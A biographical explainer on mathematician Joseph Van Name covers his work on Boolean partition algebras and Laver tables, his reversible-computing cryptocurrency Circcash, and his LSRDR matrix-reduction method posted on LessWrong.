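# Joseph Van Name: from set theory and cryptocurrency to writing about AI on LessWrong

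## Who is Joseph Van Name, and what mathematics did they work on?

Joseph Van Name is a mathematician who has written on Boolean algebras, topology, and finite structures that come from the theory of very large infinities. Van Name later turned to cryptocurrency and machine learning, and since 2023 has posted about AI on LessWrong, an online forum for long essays on reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Many of these posts concern interpretability, which means both how well people can understand the way a machine learning model produces its outputs and the research that aims at this understanding.

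Joseph Van Name's page on the MaRDI portal, an online database of mathematical research, lists seven papers from between March 2011 and December 2018, though the list is marked as incomplete. Van Name completed the dissertation *Boolean Partition Algebras* at the University of South Florida in June 2013. The last item listed is a 2018 monograph of more than 130 pages on Laver tables. Cryptocurrency code followed from 2020 and LessWrong posts from 2023. The early dates come from publication records, but most of the evidence for the later stages is Van Name's own account.

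### Boolean algebras and Stone's duality

A Boolean algebra is a set of elements with "and", "or" and "not" operations that obey the same laws as intersection, union and complement do for subsets of a set. The standard example is the collection of all subsets of a set, where the smallest element, 0, is the empty set and the largest, 1, is the whole set.

A partition divides a whole into non-overlapping pieces. The even and odd numbers partition the natural numbers into two pieces, and the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on partition them into infinitely many. In any Boolean algebra, a partition is a set of non-zero elements, any two of which have an "and" of 0, and whose combined "or" is 1. One partition refines another when each of its pieces lies inside a piece of the other.

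In 1937 the American mathematician Marshall Stone published a way to turn any Boolean algebra into a topological space. The algebra supplies only regions, so Stone had to construct the points. He started from the fact that a point determines a list of all the regions that contain it. For every region, the list includes either that region or its complement, but not both. If two regions are on the list, so is their overlap, and so is any region that contains a region on the list. Mathematicians call a list with these properties an ultrafilter, and Stone took every ultrafilter of the algebra to be a point.

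The resulting space is always compact, meaning that whenever open regions cover it, finitely many of those regions are enough to cover it. It is also totally disconnected, meaning that no part of it larger than a single point is connected. The translation also works in reverse, because the regions of the space that are both open and closed ("clopen" regions) form a Boolean algebra with exactly the same structure as the original. This two-way translation is a duality because it turns a map from one algebra to another into a map between their spaces in the opposite direction.

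### Which partitions count

Stone's construction produces only compact spaces, so it can never produce the natural numbers as a space of isolated points, which is not compact. In *Duality Between Uniform Spaces and Boolean Algebras*, Van Name (2011) got around this by adding to the algebra a choice of which partitions count.

Van Name calls the algebra B and the collection F of chosen partitions a Boolean partition algebra, written (B, F), if F is a filter that contains every two-piece partition made of an element and its complement. F is a filter if, for any two partitions in F, the partition made of all the non-zero overlaps between their pieces is also in F, and if every partition coarser than one in F is also in F. Van Name shows that, for a filter, containing all these two-piece partitions is the same as containing every finite partition.

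The points are now the ultrafilters that contain exactly one piece of each partition in F. This condition holds automatically for finite partitions but can fail for infinite ones. Van Name proves that each point can be described more concretely as a choice of one piece from every partition in F, where the piece chosen from a finer partition always lies inside the piece chosen from a coarser one.

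The resulting spaces are uniform spaces. A uniform space is a set in which one can compare how close two points are with how close two others are elsewhere, even without a numerical distance. In a non-Archimedean uniform space, the degrees of closeness come from partitions of the set, and two points are close to a given degree when they lie in the same piece. For example, infinite strings of digits can be partitioned by their first n digits, for each n. The space is complete if, for every consistent choice of one piece from each partition, some point lies in all the chosen pieces.

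The abstract of the 2011 paper describes the result as a duality between all complete non-Archimedean uniform spaces and Boolean algebras. The theorem is a little narrower on the algebraic side, because the pair (B, F) has to meet two conditions. Every non-zero element of B must belong to at least one qualifying ultrafilter, and any selection of pieces from a partition in F must have a combined "or" inside B. If a pair meets both conditions, going from algebra to space and back returns the original pair. Going from space to algebra and back likewise returns the original space, for every complete non-Archimedean uniform space. In the dissertation abstract, Van Name more carefully matches these spaces with only some of the Boolean partition algebras, which form a subcategory.

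For example, if B is the algebra of all subsets of the natural numbers and F contains only the finite partitions, then every ultrafilter is a point, because it contains exactly one piece of any finite partition. Some ultrafilters correspond to numbers. The number 7, for instance, gives the ultrafilter of all sets that contain 7. Many others contain no finite set and correspond to no number. All the ultrafilters together make up Stone's compact space for this algebra.

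If B stays the same but F contains every partition, then one partition in F splits the natural numbers into single numbers, and a point must contain exactly one of its pieces. If that piece is {7}, the point contains exactly the sets that have 7 as a member, so it is the ultrafilter that belongs to 7. The ultrafilters without finite sets contain no piece of this partition, so they are no longer points. The ultrafilters that come from numbers all remain, because each number lies in exactly one piece of any partition. The remaining points are therefore the natural numbers, each isolated from the others.

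Both choices of F come from an example in the 2011 paper, where Van Name takes all partitions with fewer than λ pieces, for some infinite cardinal λ. Taking λ to be the smallest infinite cardinal gives only the finite partitions, while the next cardinal gives every partition of the natural numbers. Both choices meet the theorem's two conditions, because any union of sets of numbers is a set of numbers and every non-empty set contains some number. In the last paragraph of the paper, Van Name derives Stone's original theorem from the case of finite partitions, using the fact that a uniform space is compact exactly when it is complete and its uniform structure needs only finitely many pieces at each degree of closeness.

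### Full clones and ultraparacompact spaces

A year later Van Name reached the same spaces with a different kind of algebra. In the two-element Boolean algebra, "and", "or" and "not" can be combined to give every function of finitely many variables. Van Name (2012), in *A Duality Between Non-Archimedean Uniform Spaces and Subdirect Powers of Full Clones*, used an infinite counterpart, the full clone of an infinite set A, in which every function of finitely many variables on A is an operation. The paper assigns to a uniform space X the algebra of all functions from X to A that are constant on each piece of some partition from X's uniform structure. If X is complete and non-Archimedean, and none of those partitions has more pieces than A has elements, this algebra determines X.

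Van Name uses this translation to prove a corollary about congruences, which are rules for treating certain elements of an algebra as equal in a way that is consistent with its operations. The simplest congruences here treat two functions as equal when they agree on some chosen set of points. Suppose a congruence has this form within every finitely generated part of the algebra, possibly with a different set of points each time. Van Name proves that if countably many elements generate the whole algebra, a single set of points defines the entire congruence. The statement is purely algebraic, but the proof uses geometry. Because the algebra is countably generated, the matching space has a distance function. An older theorem shows that when a space with a distance function is complete, the space of its closed subsets is complete too, and translating this back into algebra gives the corollary.

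Van Name's *Ultraparacompactness and Ultranormality* (2013) combines a survey of known facts with some new results. A space is ultraparacompact if, for any cover by open regions, it can be partitioned into clopen regions that each fit inside some member of the cover. Van Name lists seven equivalent descriptions of these spaces and marks two as original. According to one of the two, a space with plenty of clopen regions is ultraparacompact exactly when every family of clopen regions that covers the space and meets two conditions contains all the clopen regions. The first condition is that the family contains every clopen part of its members and every finite union of its members. The second is that, for every clopen partition of the space, the family contains the union of all the pieces that belong to it.

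It is easy to check that the natural numbers pass this test. A family that covers them must contain each number as a one-element set. These sets form a partition, so their union, the whole set of natural numbers, also belongs to the family. The note ends by connecting a class of Boolean partition algebras with ultraparacompact spaces in a version of topology that uses regions instead of points.

The MaRDI portal lists journals for two further papers of this period, one on proximity spaces in *Topology Proceedings* (2013) and one on infinite primal algebras in *Algebra Universalis* (2014). It gives no journal for the other five items, including the 2011 duality paper and the 2018 monograph.

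### Laver tables

Van Name later said that work on the next subject began around 2015. In the acknowledgement of *Generalizations of Laver Tables* (2018), Van Name credits the mathematician Mohamed Elhamdadi with first suggesting the subject and mentions several informal seminars the two held.

A Laver table is a finite multiplication table, found through research on very large infinities, whose operation distributes over itself. Its entries are the numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ, and two rules fix all of them:

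- p ∗ 1 = p + 1, except that the largest number times 1 gives 1
- p ∗ (q ∗ r) = (p ∗ q) ∗ (p ∗ r)

The second rule resembles the school rule for multiplying out a bracket, with the same operation in both roles. For each n exactly one table obeys both rules. This is the table for n = 2, with p on the left and q along the top:

| p ∗ q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
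| **2** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **4** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One can fill in the table by hand, from the bottom row up and from left to right within each row. The first rule gives the first column. For the rest, each number q + 1 is q ∗ 1, so the second rule turns p ∗ (q + 1) into (p ∗ q) ∗ (p + 1), which uses only entries already in place. For example, the law holds for p = 2, q = 1 and r = 3, because 2 ∗ (1 ∗ 3) = 2 ∗ 2 = 4 and (2 ∗ 1) ∗ (2 ∗ 3) = 3 ∗ 3 = 4. Order matters, since 1 ∗ 2 is 4 and 2 ∗ 1 is 3, and so does bracketing, since (1 ∗ 1) ∗ 1 is 3 and 1 ∗ (1 ∗ 1) is 4.

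### The link to large cardinals

The set theorist Richard Laver came across the tables in the late 1980s while studying some of the strongest axioms about infinity that anyone has proposed, although these rules don't involve infinity. A large cardinal axiom asserts that an infinite number of a certain enormous size exists, which the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, cannot prove. Many large cardinal axioms involve elementary embeddings, which are maps from one universe of sets to another that preserve the truth of every statement. Kunen's theorem rules out any such map from the whole universe to itself, except the one that leaves everything in place. A rank-into-rank embedding comes close to the case Kunen ruled out, because it maps a very tall initial stage of the universe into itself.

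Such an embedding, j, can act on another, k, to produce a third, written j ∗ k. Because j preserves true statements, it carries "k acting on l" to "j ∗ k acting on j ∗ l", which is the self-distributive law. If we number a single embedding j as 1 and define each new embedding as the previous one acting on j, then p ∗ 1 = p + 1 by definition. These embeddings are all different, but if we ignore everything above a suitable height, only 2ⁿ of them can be told apart, and their multiplication table is the Laver table of that size.

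The connection matters because the only known proofs of some facts about the tables assume large cardinals. For example, the first row of the 4-by-4 table repeats after two entries (2, 4), and the first row of the 8-by-8 table repeats after four (2, 4, 6, 8). At 16 by 16 it still repeats after four. At 32 by 32 and 64 by 64, it repeats after eight, according to the monograph's appendix. This length grows without limit as the tables get bigger if a rank-into-rank embedding exists, and Van Name notes that a somewhat weaker large cardinal axiom is enough. In 2018 nobody knew a proof from ZFC alone.

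Computation is little help here. The first table in which the row runs through more than 32 entries before repeating has size 2ⁿ for some n greater than Ack(9, Ack(8, Ack(8, 254))). Ack is the Ackermann function, a standard example of a function that grows extremely fast. The best algorithm Van Name cites, by Randall Dougherty, can calculate entries only up to n = 48.

It is less clear whether the large cardinals are necessary. Around 1989 Laver used one to show that an algorithm can decide whether two expressions in a single variable are equal by the self-distributive law alone. The French mathematician Patrick Dehornoy soon proved the same result without any such axiom, and the fact about the first row might also be provable without one. That fact is known to be independent of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, a weak system for reasoning about finite objects, which limits how simple a proof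 could be. But ZFC is far stronger, and a proof in ordinary mathematics remains possible. In a talk for the *Topology Seminar* at the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences, Dehornoy called the reliance on unprovable axioms "a quite unusual and paradoxical situation". Biane (2019), in *Laver Tables and Combinatorics*, remarked that specialists in combinatorics seemed to have missed the tables altogether.

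### What the 2018 monograph adds

The most accessible generalisation in the monograph is the multigenic Laver table, which is built from any number of starting elements rather than from the single element 1. Its entries are strings of letters. Multiplying a string by a single letter adds that letter to the end, just as p ∗ 1 = p + 1 in an ordinary Laver table, unless the string is full, meaning that nothing can follow it. A full string leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, like the bottom row of the table above, which reads 1, 2, 3, 4. The self-distributive law is then a guide to filling in the remaining products.

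The letters 0 and 1 form six strings of at most two letters: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Here 0 ∗ (1 ∗ 0) is 0 ∗ 10, which equals 00. The other side of the law, (0 ∗ 1) ∗ (0 ∗ 0), is 01 ∗ 00, which also equals 00 because 01 already has two letters. With only one letter, each string is determined by its length, and the construction gives the classical tables.

This recipe does not always produce an operation that obeys the law throughout. Van Name proves that the law holds exactly when any string times a full string gives a full string. Allowing all strings up to length 2ⁿ always meets this condition. Other choices mostly fail, and Van Name counts only 147 multigenic Laver tables on two letters with at most 120 elements. The monograph also covers operations that take more than two inputs and algebras in which only some of the operations distribute.

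The aim is to keep the features of the original embeddings without the infinite sets. One feature is composition, which means doing one embedding after another. In the classical tables, applying q and then p gives p ∗ (q + 1) − 1, or just p when q is the largest number, a formula known before the generalisations. In the 4-by-4 table, composing 1 with itself gives 4 − 1 = 3. This is correct, because multiplying by 1 twice turns every number into 4, and so does multiplying by 3 once. Another feature is an embedding's critical point, the first infinite number that it moves. In the tables, the largest power of 2 that divides a number indicates how high its critical point is. Van Name shows that both notions carry over to a wide class of self-distributive algebras without using embeddings.

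Much of the monograph's evidence is experimental. If one colours the cells of a grid according to which values appear in each row of a table, the coloured cells fall within a Sierpinski triangle, the fractal made by repeatedly removing the middle of a triangle. Van Name found many more patterns of this kind in the multigenic tables and writes that most of them have no proof or other explanation. Van Name also hoped that the new algebras would yield further theorems about finite objects that can be proved only using large cardinals, and reports some first results of that sort for which no proof from ZFC was known. A late section discusses possible uses of these algebras in cryptography.

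## What did Van Name design in cryptocurrency, and why reversible computing?

Van Name's 2018 monograph already discussed uses of self-distributive algebras in cryptography, and the next project on record was a cryptocurrency, Circcash. In the documentation for its code, *Circcash integration/staging tree* (2020), Van Name wrote that mining the coin would speed up the development of reversible computing hardware. A reversible computer can undo every step of a computation, so it erases no information. Because erasing information takes energy, such a computer could in principle use far less.

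### Why erasing a bit costs energy

A computer stores a bit as one of two physical states, such as a high or a low voltage. Erasing the bit sets it to a fixed state, say 0, whatever it was before, so the memory no longer shows its earlier value. But under the laws that govern the smallest parts of the device, different starting states never lead to the same final state, so the information about the earlier value must still be somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

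In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, this minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a gigabyte could therefore release as little as 25 trillionths of a joule.

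Real computers use much more energy than Landauer's limit. An answer to the LessWrong question *does reversible computation let you compute the complexity*, from around 2023, puts the practical minimum at about 100 kT for each reliable irreversible operation, roughly 140 times the limit, because thermal noise would make operations that use less energy unreliable. The answer is almost certainly Van Name's, since it makes the same case for reversible mining as Circcash does. Van Name concludes that conventional hardware has little room left to improve, and that high-performance computing will eventually have to become at least partly reversible.

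### Gates that keep their inputs

Ordinary chips constantly lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, as ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* points out.

A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It takes three bits, a, b and c, leaves a and b as they are, and flips c if both a and b are 1. If c starts as 0, it ends as "a AND b". Applying the gate again undoes the step. The gate is named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli. In *Reversible Computing*, Toffoli (1980) developed a theory of computing from invertible parts and argued that it matches physics more closely, since physicists presume that the microscopic laws are reversible.

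Enough Toffoli gates can carry out any computation, but they leave extra bits behind, and erasing these would lose the energy saving. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, proposed copying the answer and then running the computation backwards, which returns every other bit to its starting value. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the computer has to store all the intermediate results until it starts running backwards.

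Bennett later found a way to save memory, which can be described as a game with pebbles on a row of squares. Each square is a stage of the computation, and a pebble on it means that the result of that stage is in memory. A player may always add or remove a pebble on the first square, but may do so on any other square only if the square before it has a pebble. The aim is to finish with a pebble on the last square and no others.

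With four squares, the player can put pebbles on 1 and 2, remove 1, put pebbles on 3 and 4, and remove 3. To clear square 2, the player has to put a pebble back on 1, remove 2, and remove 1 again. This takes nine moves instead of four, but uses at most three pebbles. The same strategy on 128 squares takes 2,187 moves and eight pebbles, while going forward and back takes 255 moves and 128 pebbles.

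In the LessWrong answer, Van Name recommends the game for children and gives Bennett's general result. A computation with T steps and S units of memory can run reversibly in time proportional to T(T/S)^ε, using memory proportional to S(1 + log(T/S)). ε can be any positive number, but a smaller ε reduces the time and increases the memory. Van Name calls these overheads very modest, but they still matter in practice, because a chip that needs more steps and more memory must save a lot of energy on each step to use less energy overall. *Separations of reversible and irreversible space-time complexity classes* makes the same point, and includes a conjecture that every general method needs extra time or extra memory.

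### Circcash and its puzzle

Proof of work is a puzzle that computers must solve to add a block of transactions to a cryptocurrency's ledger. In Bitcoin, a miner feeds the proposed block and a trial number into a hash function, which scrambles them into a number that looks random. The miner keeps changing the trial number until the result starts with enough zeros, which wins the miner new coins. Finding a solution takes a huge number of tries, but checking it takes only one. According to *Equihash*, a paper on a different puzzle, a Bitcoin miner at the time needed 2⁶⁸ tries on average to earn 25 bitcoins.

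Van Name adapted Circcash from the code of Litecoin, an earlier fork of Bitcoin. The main change was a new mining puzzle, Hashspin. Miners would receive 10 new coins per block, with a block about every two minutes. Bitcoin's reward halves every few years, but Van Name kept this one constant "to better advance science". A development fund would take 12.5% of the new coins until the currency was four years old and miners had made a set number of tries, though the developers could end the fund sooner.

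Van Name's documentation explains what Hashspin is for but not how it works, and refers readers to a whitepaper. Readers therefore can't use it to check how well the puzzle suits reversible chips.

The general problem is older than Circcash. Hal Finney, who received the first Bitcoin transaction, raised it in January 2009, the month Bitcoin started. In *Proof of Work -> atmospheric carbon* (Finney, 2009), he asked whether any proof of work could run on reversible logic alone. He saw two places where ordinary mining erases information. Most hash functions use many irreversible steps internally, and the miner has to erase each failed result before the next try.

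Finney suggested replacing the hash function with an invertible one, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The rules would then have to fix some bits of both the input and the output, because otherwise a miner could pick a winning output and work backwards. An invertible function would reduce the leftover bits inside each try, but failed results would still pile up. Finney considered making each try very slow to leave fewer results to erase, but this would also slow down everyone who checks the solution, and Finney left the question open.

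In the discussion under the LessWrong answer, Van Name wrote that a mining puzzle can be 99.9% reversible without the usual overhead in time or memory. Van Name did not derive the figure there, but it is plausible. If each try consists of 100,000 reversible gate operations, after which the miner erases a 100-bit result, about 99.9% of the operations are reversible. No pebble strategy is necessary because an invertible function leaves nothing else to erase. Checking a solution would still take an ordinary computer far less than a second.

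Erasing the results would also take little energy in theory. At Landauer's limit, erasing a 256-bit result 2⁶⁸ times takes about 220 joules, which a 60-watt bulb uses in less than four seconds. Almost all the energy in mining goes into the operations within each try, which an invertible puzzle makes reversible.

Such a puzzle resembles a block cipher, an encryption method like AES that scrambles fixed-size blocks of data with a secret key. A hidden pattern in the scrambling could let some miners solve the puzzle faster. Van Name's machine learning method, LSRDR, came out of testing small ciphers for weaknesses.

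### Would the rewards produce the hardware?

Van Name argues that mining could be the first profitable use of reversible chips. A general-purpose reversible computer would need new software and would have to overcome the overheads that Bennett studied. A mining chip only has to repeat one fixed calculation, so a much simpler device could be worth buying. Electricity is also one of a miner's main costs, which gives miners a reason to buy efficient chips. Van Name added that people will mine cryptocurrency anyway, so the energy might as well support research, and that Bitcoin would have been better with a reversible puzzle from the start.

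Whether mining can finance a new kind of chip depends largely on the coin's price. Circcash's rules create 7,200 coins a day, of which 6,300 go to miners, or about 2.3 million a year. Miners would earn $10 million a year if each coin sold for about $4.35. By comparison, Bitcoin paid miners about $13 billion a year in new coins when its price was $40,000 and its reward was 6.25 coins per block. Rewards on that scale could plausibly finance such a chip, but those from a new coin with few buyers could not.

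Van Name recognised this problem in the LessWrong discussion, writing that the only downside of reversible mining was that it had no market value, and blaming a lack of education among cryptocurrency users. Elsewhere on the site, Van Name argued that mining designed to advance science ought to attract much more money, and saw its failure to do so as a sign that society undervalues mathematics. But even a buyer who cares about reversible computing has little reason to hold the coin unless others will want it later, because everyone would benefit from better hardware whether or not they had bought the coin.

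A high price might not be enough either, because miners could use ordinary hardware. Van Name explains in a LessWrong answer that a conventional computer can imitate any reversible computation without taking extra steps. Circcash came with a Windows program and instructions for Ubuntu, so anyone could have mined it on a normal computer. If the coin had become valuable, the quickest way to profit would probably have been to build conventional chips specialised for Hashspin, and reversible chips would have had to compete with those.

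That competition is harder than Landauer's limit suggests. According to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, avoiding heat altogether usually means running infinitely slowly, and the conventional view is that the energy a reversible computer loses is proportional to its speed. If halving the speed halves the energy per operation, a miner can save electricity by running chips at half speed, but then needs twice as many to make the same number of tries, and the savings have to pay for the extra chips. Gidney, a computer scientist who writes about quantum computing, adds that reversible machines also need energy for other things, including correcting errors.

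Bitcoin Wiki's *BIP 0052* proposes a similar plan for photonic (light-based) processors. It would give Bitcoin a puzzle that these processors would solve most efficiently, which would shift miners' spending from electricity to equipment. Its backers describe photonic processors as a technology that had already emerged, whereas Hashspin would reward hardware that did not yet exist in an energy-efficient form, and only once a chip worked well enough to win. The development fund could have paid for earlier research, but Van Name's documentation does not specify how the developers would spend it.

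There is no known launch announcement, exchange listing or price for Circcash. The code shows that Van Name produced software people could install, but it is unclear how many people mined the coin, if any, and there is no evidence that it led anyone to work on reversible hardware.

### Van Name's forecasts and the state of the hardware

In an answer on LessWrong, Van Name predicted energy-efficient reversible computers "in the foreseeable future", with cryptocurrency mining as their first potential application, and expected reversible computing to replace conventional computing eventually. Van Name cited research by Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler on molecular machines that could use orders of magnitude less energy than Landauer's limit, but acknowledged that they seemed very difficult to manufacture. In the discussion, Van Name blamed slow progress on a lack of funding and interest, and said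 the field deserved no more scepticism than quantum computing or AI.

Van Name also applied the forecast to AI, arguing that conventional chips were running out of improvements and that AI that surpassed humans would need either reversible hardware or very large advances in algorithms. Van Name therefore expected an "AI fall", a milder slowdown than the "AI winters" of earlier decades. Another participant replied that such AI was already approaching on existing hardware and would arrive before a mining scheme could produce a new generation of chips. The reply has held up better so far, since AI has advanced rapidly on conventional chips, although Van Name gave no dates.

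In the 1990s, researchers at MIT built and tested Pendulum, a fully reversible microprocessor with 18 instructions. It is harder to make one that saves enough energy to be worth using. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that after decades of research, reversible computers "may soon power AI". The article features Michael Frank, who gave up an early interest in AI in the 1990s to study the physical limits of computing.

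Vaire, a company trying to commercialise reversible computing, makes much the same case against conventional chips as Van Name. As transistors become denser, heat becomes a bigger obstacle, and the industry increasingly relies on small improvements. Vaire's alternative is adiabatic computing, which can use ordinary transistors. The circuits change their voltages gradually and recover much of the energy instead of losing it as heat. 4 gravitons' *Bonus info for Reversible Computing and Megastructures* (2025) describes more exotic approaches, including DNA in solution and "ballistic" designs that compute with something like colliding billiard balls. Early ballistic designs were so delicate that a few stray photons from a distant star could disrupt them. Frank and others have since found ways around the problem of coordinating the collisions, and some groups have experimented with superconducting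 versions.

Commercial interest in reversible computing has so far centred on AI rather than cryptocurrency, the market Van Name had in mind. When Physics World interviewed Hannah Earley, co-founder of Vaire, it introduced reversible computing as a possible way to cut AI's energy use.

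## How did testing ciphers lead to machine learning and LessWrong?

Van Name had to design a new cryptographic algorithm to give Circcash a puzzle that suited reversible hardware, and new algorithms often have weaknesses that their designers miss. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices* (2023), Van Name admits launching the coin without being able to test the puzzle's security thoroughly. Van Name then developed new ways of testing it, including LSRDR, and came to think LSRDR had much more potential in machine learning.

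### Looking for patterns in a cipher

The best-known block cipher is AES, which the US government adopted as a standard in NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). Many block ciphers repeat a fairly simple scrambling step, called a round, and mix in part of the key between rounds.

*Markov Eigenvalues* (Daemen and Rasoozadeh, 2024) outlines how an attacker can exploit this design. The attacker looks for a pattern that survives every round but the last, and that a random scrambling would probably not show. After collecting many pairs of original and scrambled blocks, the attacker guesses part of the last round's key and uses it to undo that round. If the guess is right, the pattern appears. A mining puzzle has no secret key to steal, but a pattern could still give some miners a shortcut.

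A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another, and it can represent what a cipher does to every possible block. A two-bit block, for example, has four possible values (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a round with a given key reorders them. The matching 4-by-4 matrix has a 1 wherever the round sends the column's block to the row's block, and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two such matrices gives the effect of one round after another. A round with r possible keys becomes a list of r matrices, one for each key.

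In the comment about Circcash, Van Name mentions matrices with 2³² − 1 rows and columns but doesn't explain how to build them. The size fits this construction for 32-bit blocks, since there are 2³² such blocks. The missing 1 would be the mixture that contains every block in equal parts, which an analyst can leave out because it stays the same however a key reorders the blocks.

Van Name had not finished testing Circcash in this way because matrices of that size needed more computing power. A single column of 2³² numbers takes about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Small ciphers are much easier to handle, but AES uses 128-bit blocks, so nobody could write out its full matrices. Van Name later reported in *Joseph Van Name's Shortform* that models measuring the security of AES were "very easy to train", but did not say in that remark how secure AES turned out to be or how he represented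 the cipher.

### Comparing two lists of matrices

When a matrix only stretches or shrinks vectors in some direction, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. The spectral radius of a matrix, written ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it determines how fast the matrix's powers grow or shrink. For example, the matrix diag(2, 0) doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so its spectral radius is 2, and applying it ten times multiplies the first coordinate by 1,024.

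The spectral radius reflects what a matrix does when applied repeatedly, and ignores one-off effects. If a matrix replaces the first coordinate with 100 times the second and sets the second to zero, its spectral radius is 0, because applying it twice turns every vector into zero. This focus on repeated action suits ciphers, which apply similar rounds repeatedly. But every reordering of blocks has a spectral radius of exactly 1, so looking at one key at a time reveals nothing, and Van Name compares whole lists instead.

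The comparison uses the tensor product A ⊗ B, a larger matrix made by replacing each entry of A with that entry times the whole of B. For two lists of real matrices, (A₁, …, Aᵣ) and (X₁, …, Xᵣ), Van Name defines the similarity as

ρ(A₁⊗X₁ + … + Aᵣ⊗Xᵣ) / √[ρ(A₁⊗A₁ + … + Aᵣ⊗Aᵣ) × ρ(X₁⊗X₁ + … + Xᵣ⊗Xᵣ)]

The calculation takes the tensor product of each matrix in the first list with its partner in the second, adds these products, and finds the spectral radius of the sum. It then divides this by the square root of the product of the two spectral radii found by pairing each list with itself in the same way. The result is always between 0 and 1. If all the matrices are single numbers, each list is a vector, and the result is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The matrices in the second list may be smaller than those in the first.

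Van Name tried the measure on random matrices while studying cryptographic functions. Two unrelated lists of r random matrices had a similarity of about 1/√r, which is 0.1 for lists of 100. Van Name also compared a list with copies that kept only a quarter of each matrix's entries. The similarity was about 0.5 when the entries were chosen at random and the rest set to zero, and about 0.71 when only the top-left corner was kept, with half the rows and half the columns. Van Name concluded that the smaller matrices capture the behaviour of the originals more efficiently.

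### The best small imitation

An L2,d-spectral radius dimensionality reduction (LSRDR) is a list of d-by-d matrices that imitates a list of larger, n-by-n matrices. Its similarity to the originals is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the smaller matrices improves it. Van Name usually finds an LSRDR by gradient ascent, which starts with random matrices and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the similarity fastest.

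The simplest case reduces two 2-by-2 matrices to single numbers. Let A₁ = diag(2, 0) and A₂ = diag(0, 1), so that A₁ acts only on the first coordinate and A₂ only on the second. Call the two numbers x₁ and x₂. The sum x₁A₁ + x₂A₂ is diag(2x₁, x₂), which has a spectral radius of max(2|x₁|, |x₂|). Pairing the original list with itself gives a spectral radius of 4, whose square root is 2, and pairing the numbers with themselves gives x₁² + x₂². The similarity is therefore

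max(2|x₁|, |x₂|) / (2√(x₁² + x₂²))

At (1, 0) the similarity is 1, the highest possible value. This solution keeps the doubling of the first coordinate and discards A₂. At (0, 1) the similarity is only 1/2. This solution keeps A₂ and discards the stronger matrix, A₁, but it is still a local optimum. To reach the better solution from there, the search would have to pass through points such as (1, 2), where the similarity is about 0.45. A search that starts in a random direction reaches the better solution about 70% of the time and otherwise gets stuck at the weaker one.

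The smaller list can get a perfect score of 1 while losing part of the original. The solution (1, 0) does so even though it contains nothing of A₂, because the spectral radius of the original list depends only on its strongest part. An LSRDR mainly captures the original's dominant behaviour and may not keep enough information to recover the rest.

Both solutions in the example come from restricting A₁ and A₂ to one coordinate. Van Name observed something similar for larger matrices. A single projection, which keeps some directions and removes others, typically turns all the large matrices into the small ones, apart from a constant factor and a choice of coordinates.

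In *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices*, Van Name applied the method to graphs, which are networks of nodes and connections. Each matrix in the list represents one connection, and the worked example corresponds to a graph of two nodes that connect only to themselves. In experiments from 14 to 19 August 2023, the LSRDR typically kept a set of d nodes and dropped the rest. This was usually the set with the highest spectral radius, which measures how fast the number of routes within the set grows with their length.

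For example, in a triangle, where all three nodes connect to each other, every step offers two choices, so the number of routes doubles with each step. In a chain of three nodes, it grows by a factor of only about 1.41 per step. An LSRDR used to select three nodes from a simple graph containing both should therefore select the triangle. A triangle is a clique, meaning a group in which every node connects to every other. Finding cliques of a given size is NP-complete, which means that probably no efficient method works for all graphs, so Van Name expected LSRDRs to fail on exceptionally difficult ones. He presented the results as observations that still needed a fuller theory.

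### From ciphers to data

If a few small matrices imitate a cipher much better than they imitate random reorderings, the cipher may contain a pattern worth investigating. Van Name also proposed that if a method works for simple rounds but fails for a complicated one, the failure suggests that the complicated round is secure. This is weak evidence by itself, because a search can fail for other reasons, such as badly chosen settings, and a cipher that resists one test may fail another.

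Van Name made this proposal in a LessWrong comment on the singular value decomposition, a standard way of simplifying a matrix. The decomposition always returns an answer, useful or not, and treats the matrix as a single object. Van Name argued that the weights in a layer of a neural network make more sense as a list of rows or columns, because the network processes the numbers separately before and after it applies the matrix. A method for lists of matrices can handle such a list, since multiplying each row or column by itself turns it into a matrix.

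Van Name tested the idea on two groups of random points. Points in the first group varied widely in the first half of their coordinates and little in the second half, and points in the second group did the reverse. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, can't separate the groups, because together they vary equally in every coordinate. The LSRDR approximately picked out the first half of the coordinates, so it found one group's pattern instead of averaging the two. As in the worked example, it kept one part and dropped the other, although here neither part was meant to be stronger.

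### The first posts on LessWrong

Van Name's early comments on LessWrong covered many subjects, including Laver tables, scientific mining and the physical limits of computers. In one of the earliest, he set out to "completely interpret" the result of an evolutionary computation, a search that makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The result was a matroid, a finite set with a collection of subsets, called bases, that are all the same size. Given any two bases, one can replace any element found only in the first with some element found only in the second and still have a basis.

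The search produced a matroid on nine elements, in which 68 of the 126 four-element subsets were bases. To find a simpler description, Van Name applied an operation called rowmotion, which replaces a collection of subsets with the smallest sets that aren't contained in any of them. If the collection consists of the three pairs from {1, 2, 3}, for example, the next collection contains only the full set {1, 2, 3}. Every step can be undone, so repeating the operation eventually brings back the original collection, which takes five steps for the three pairs.

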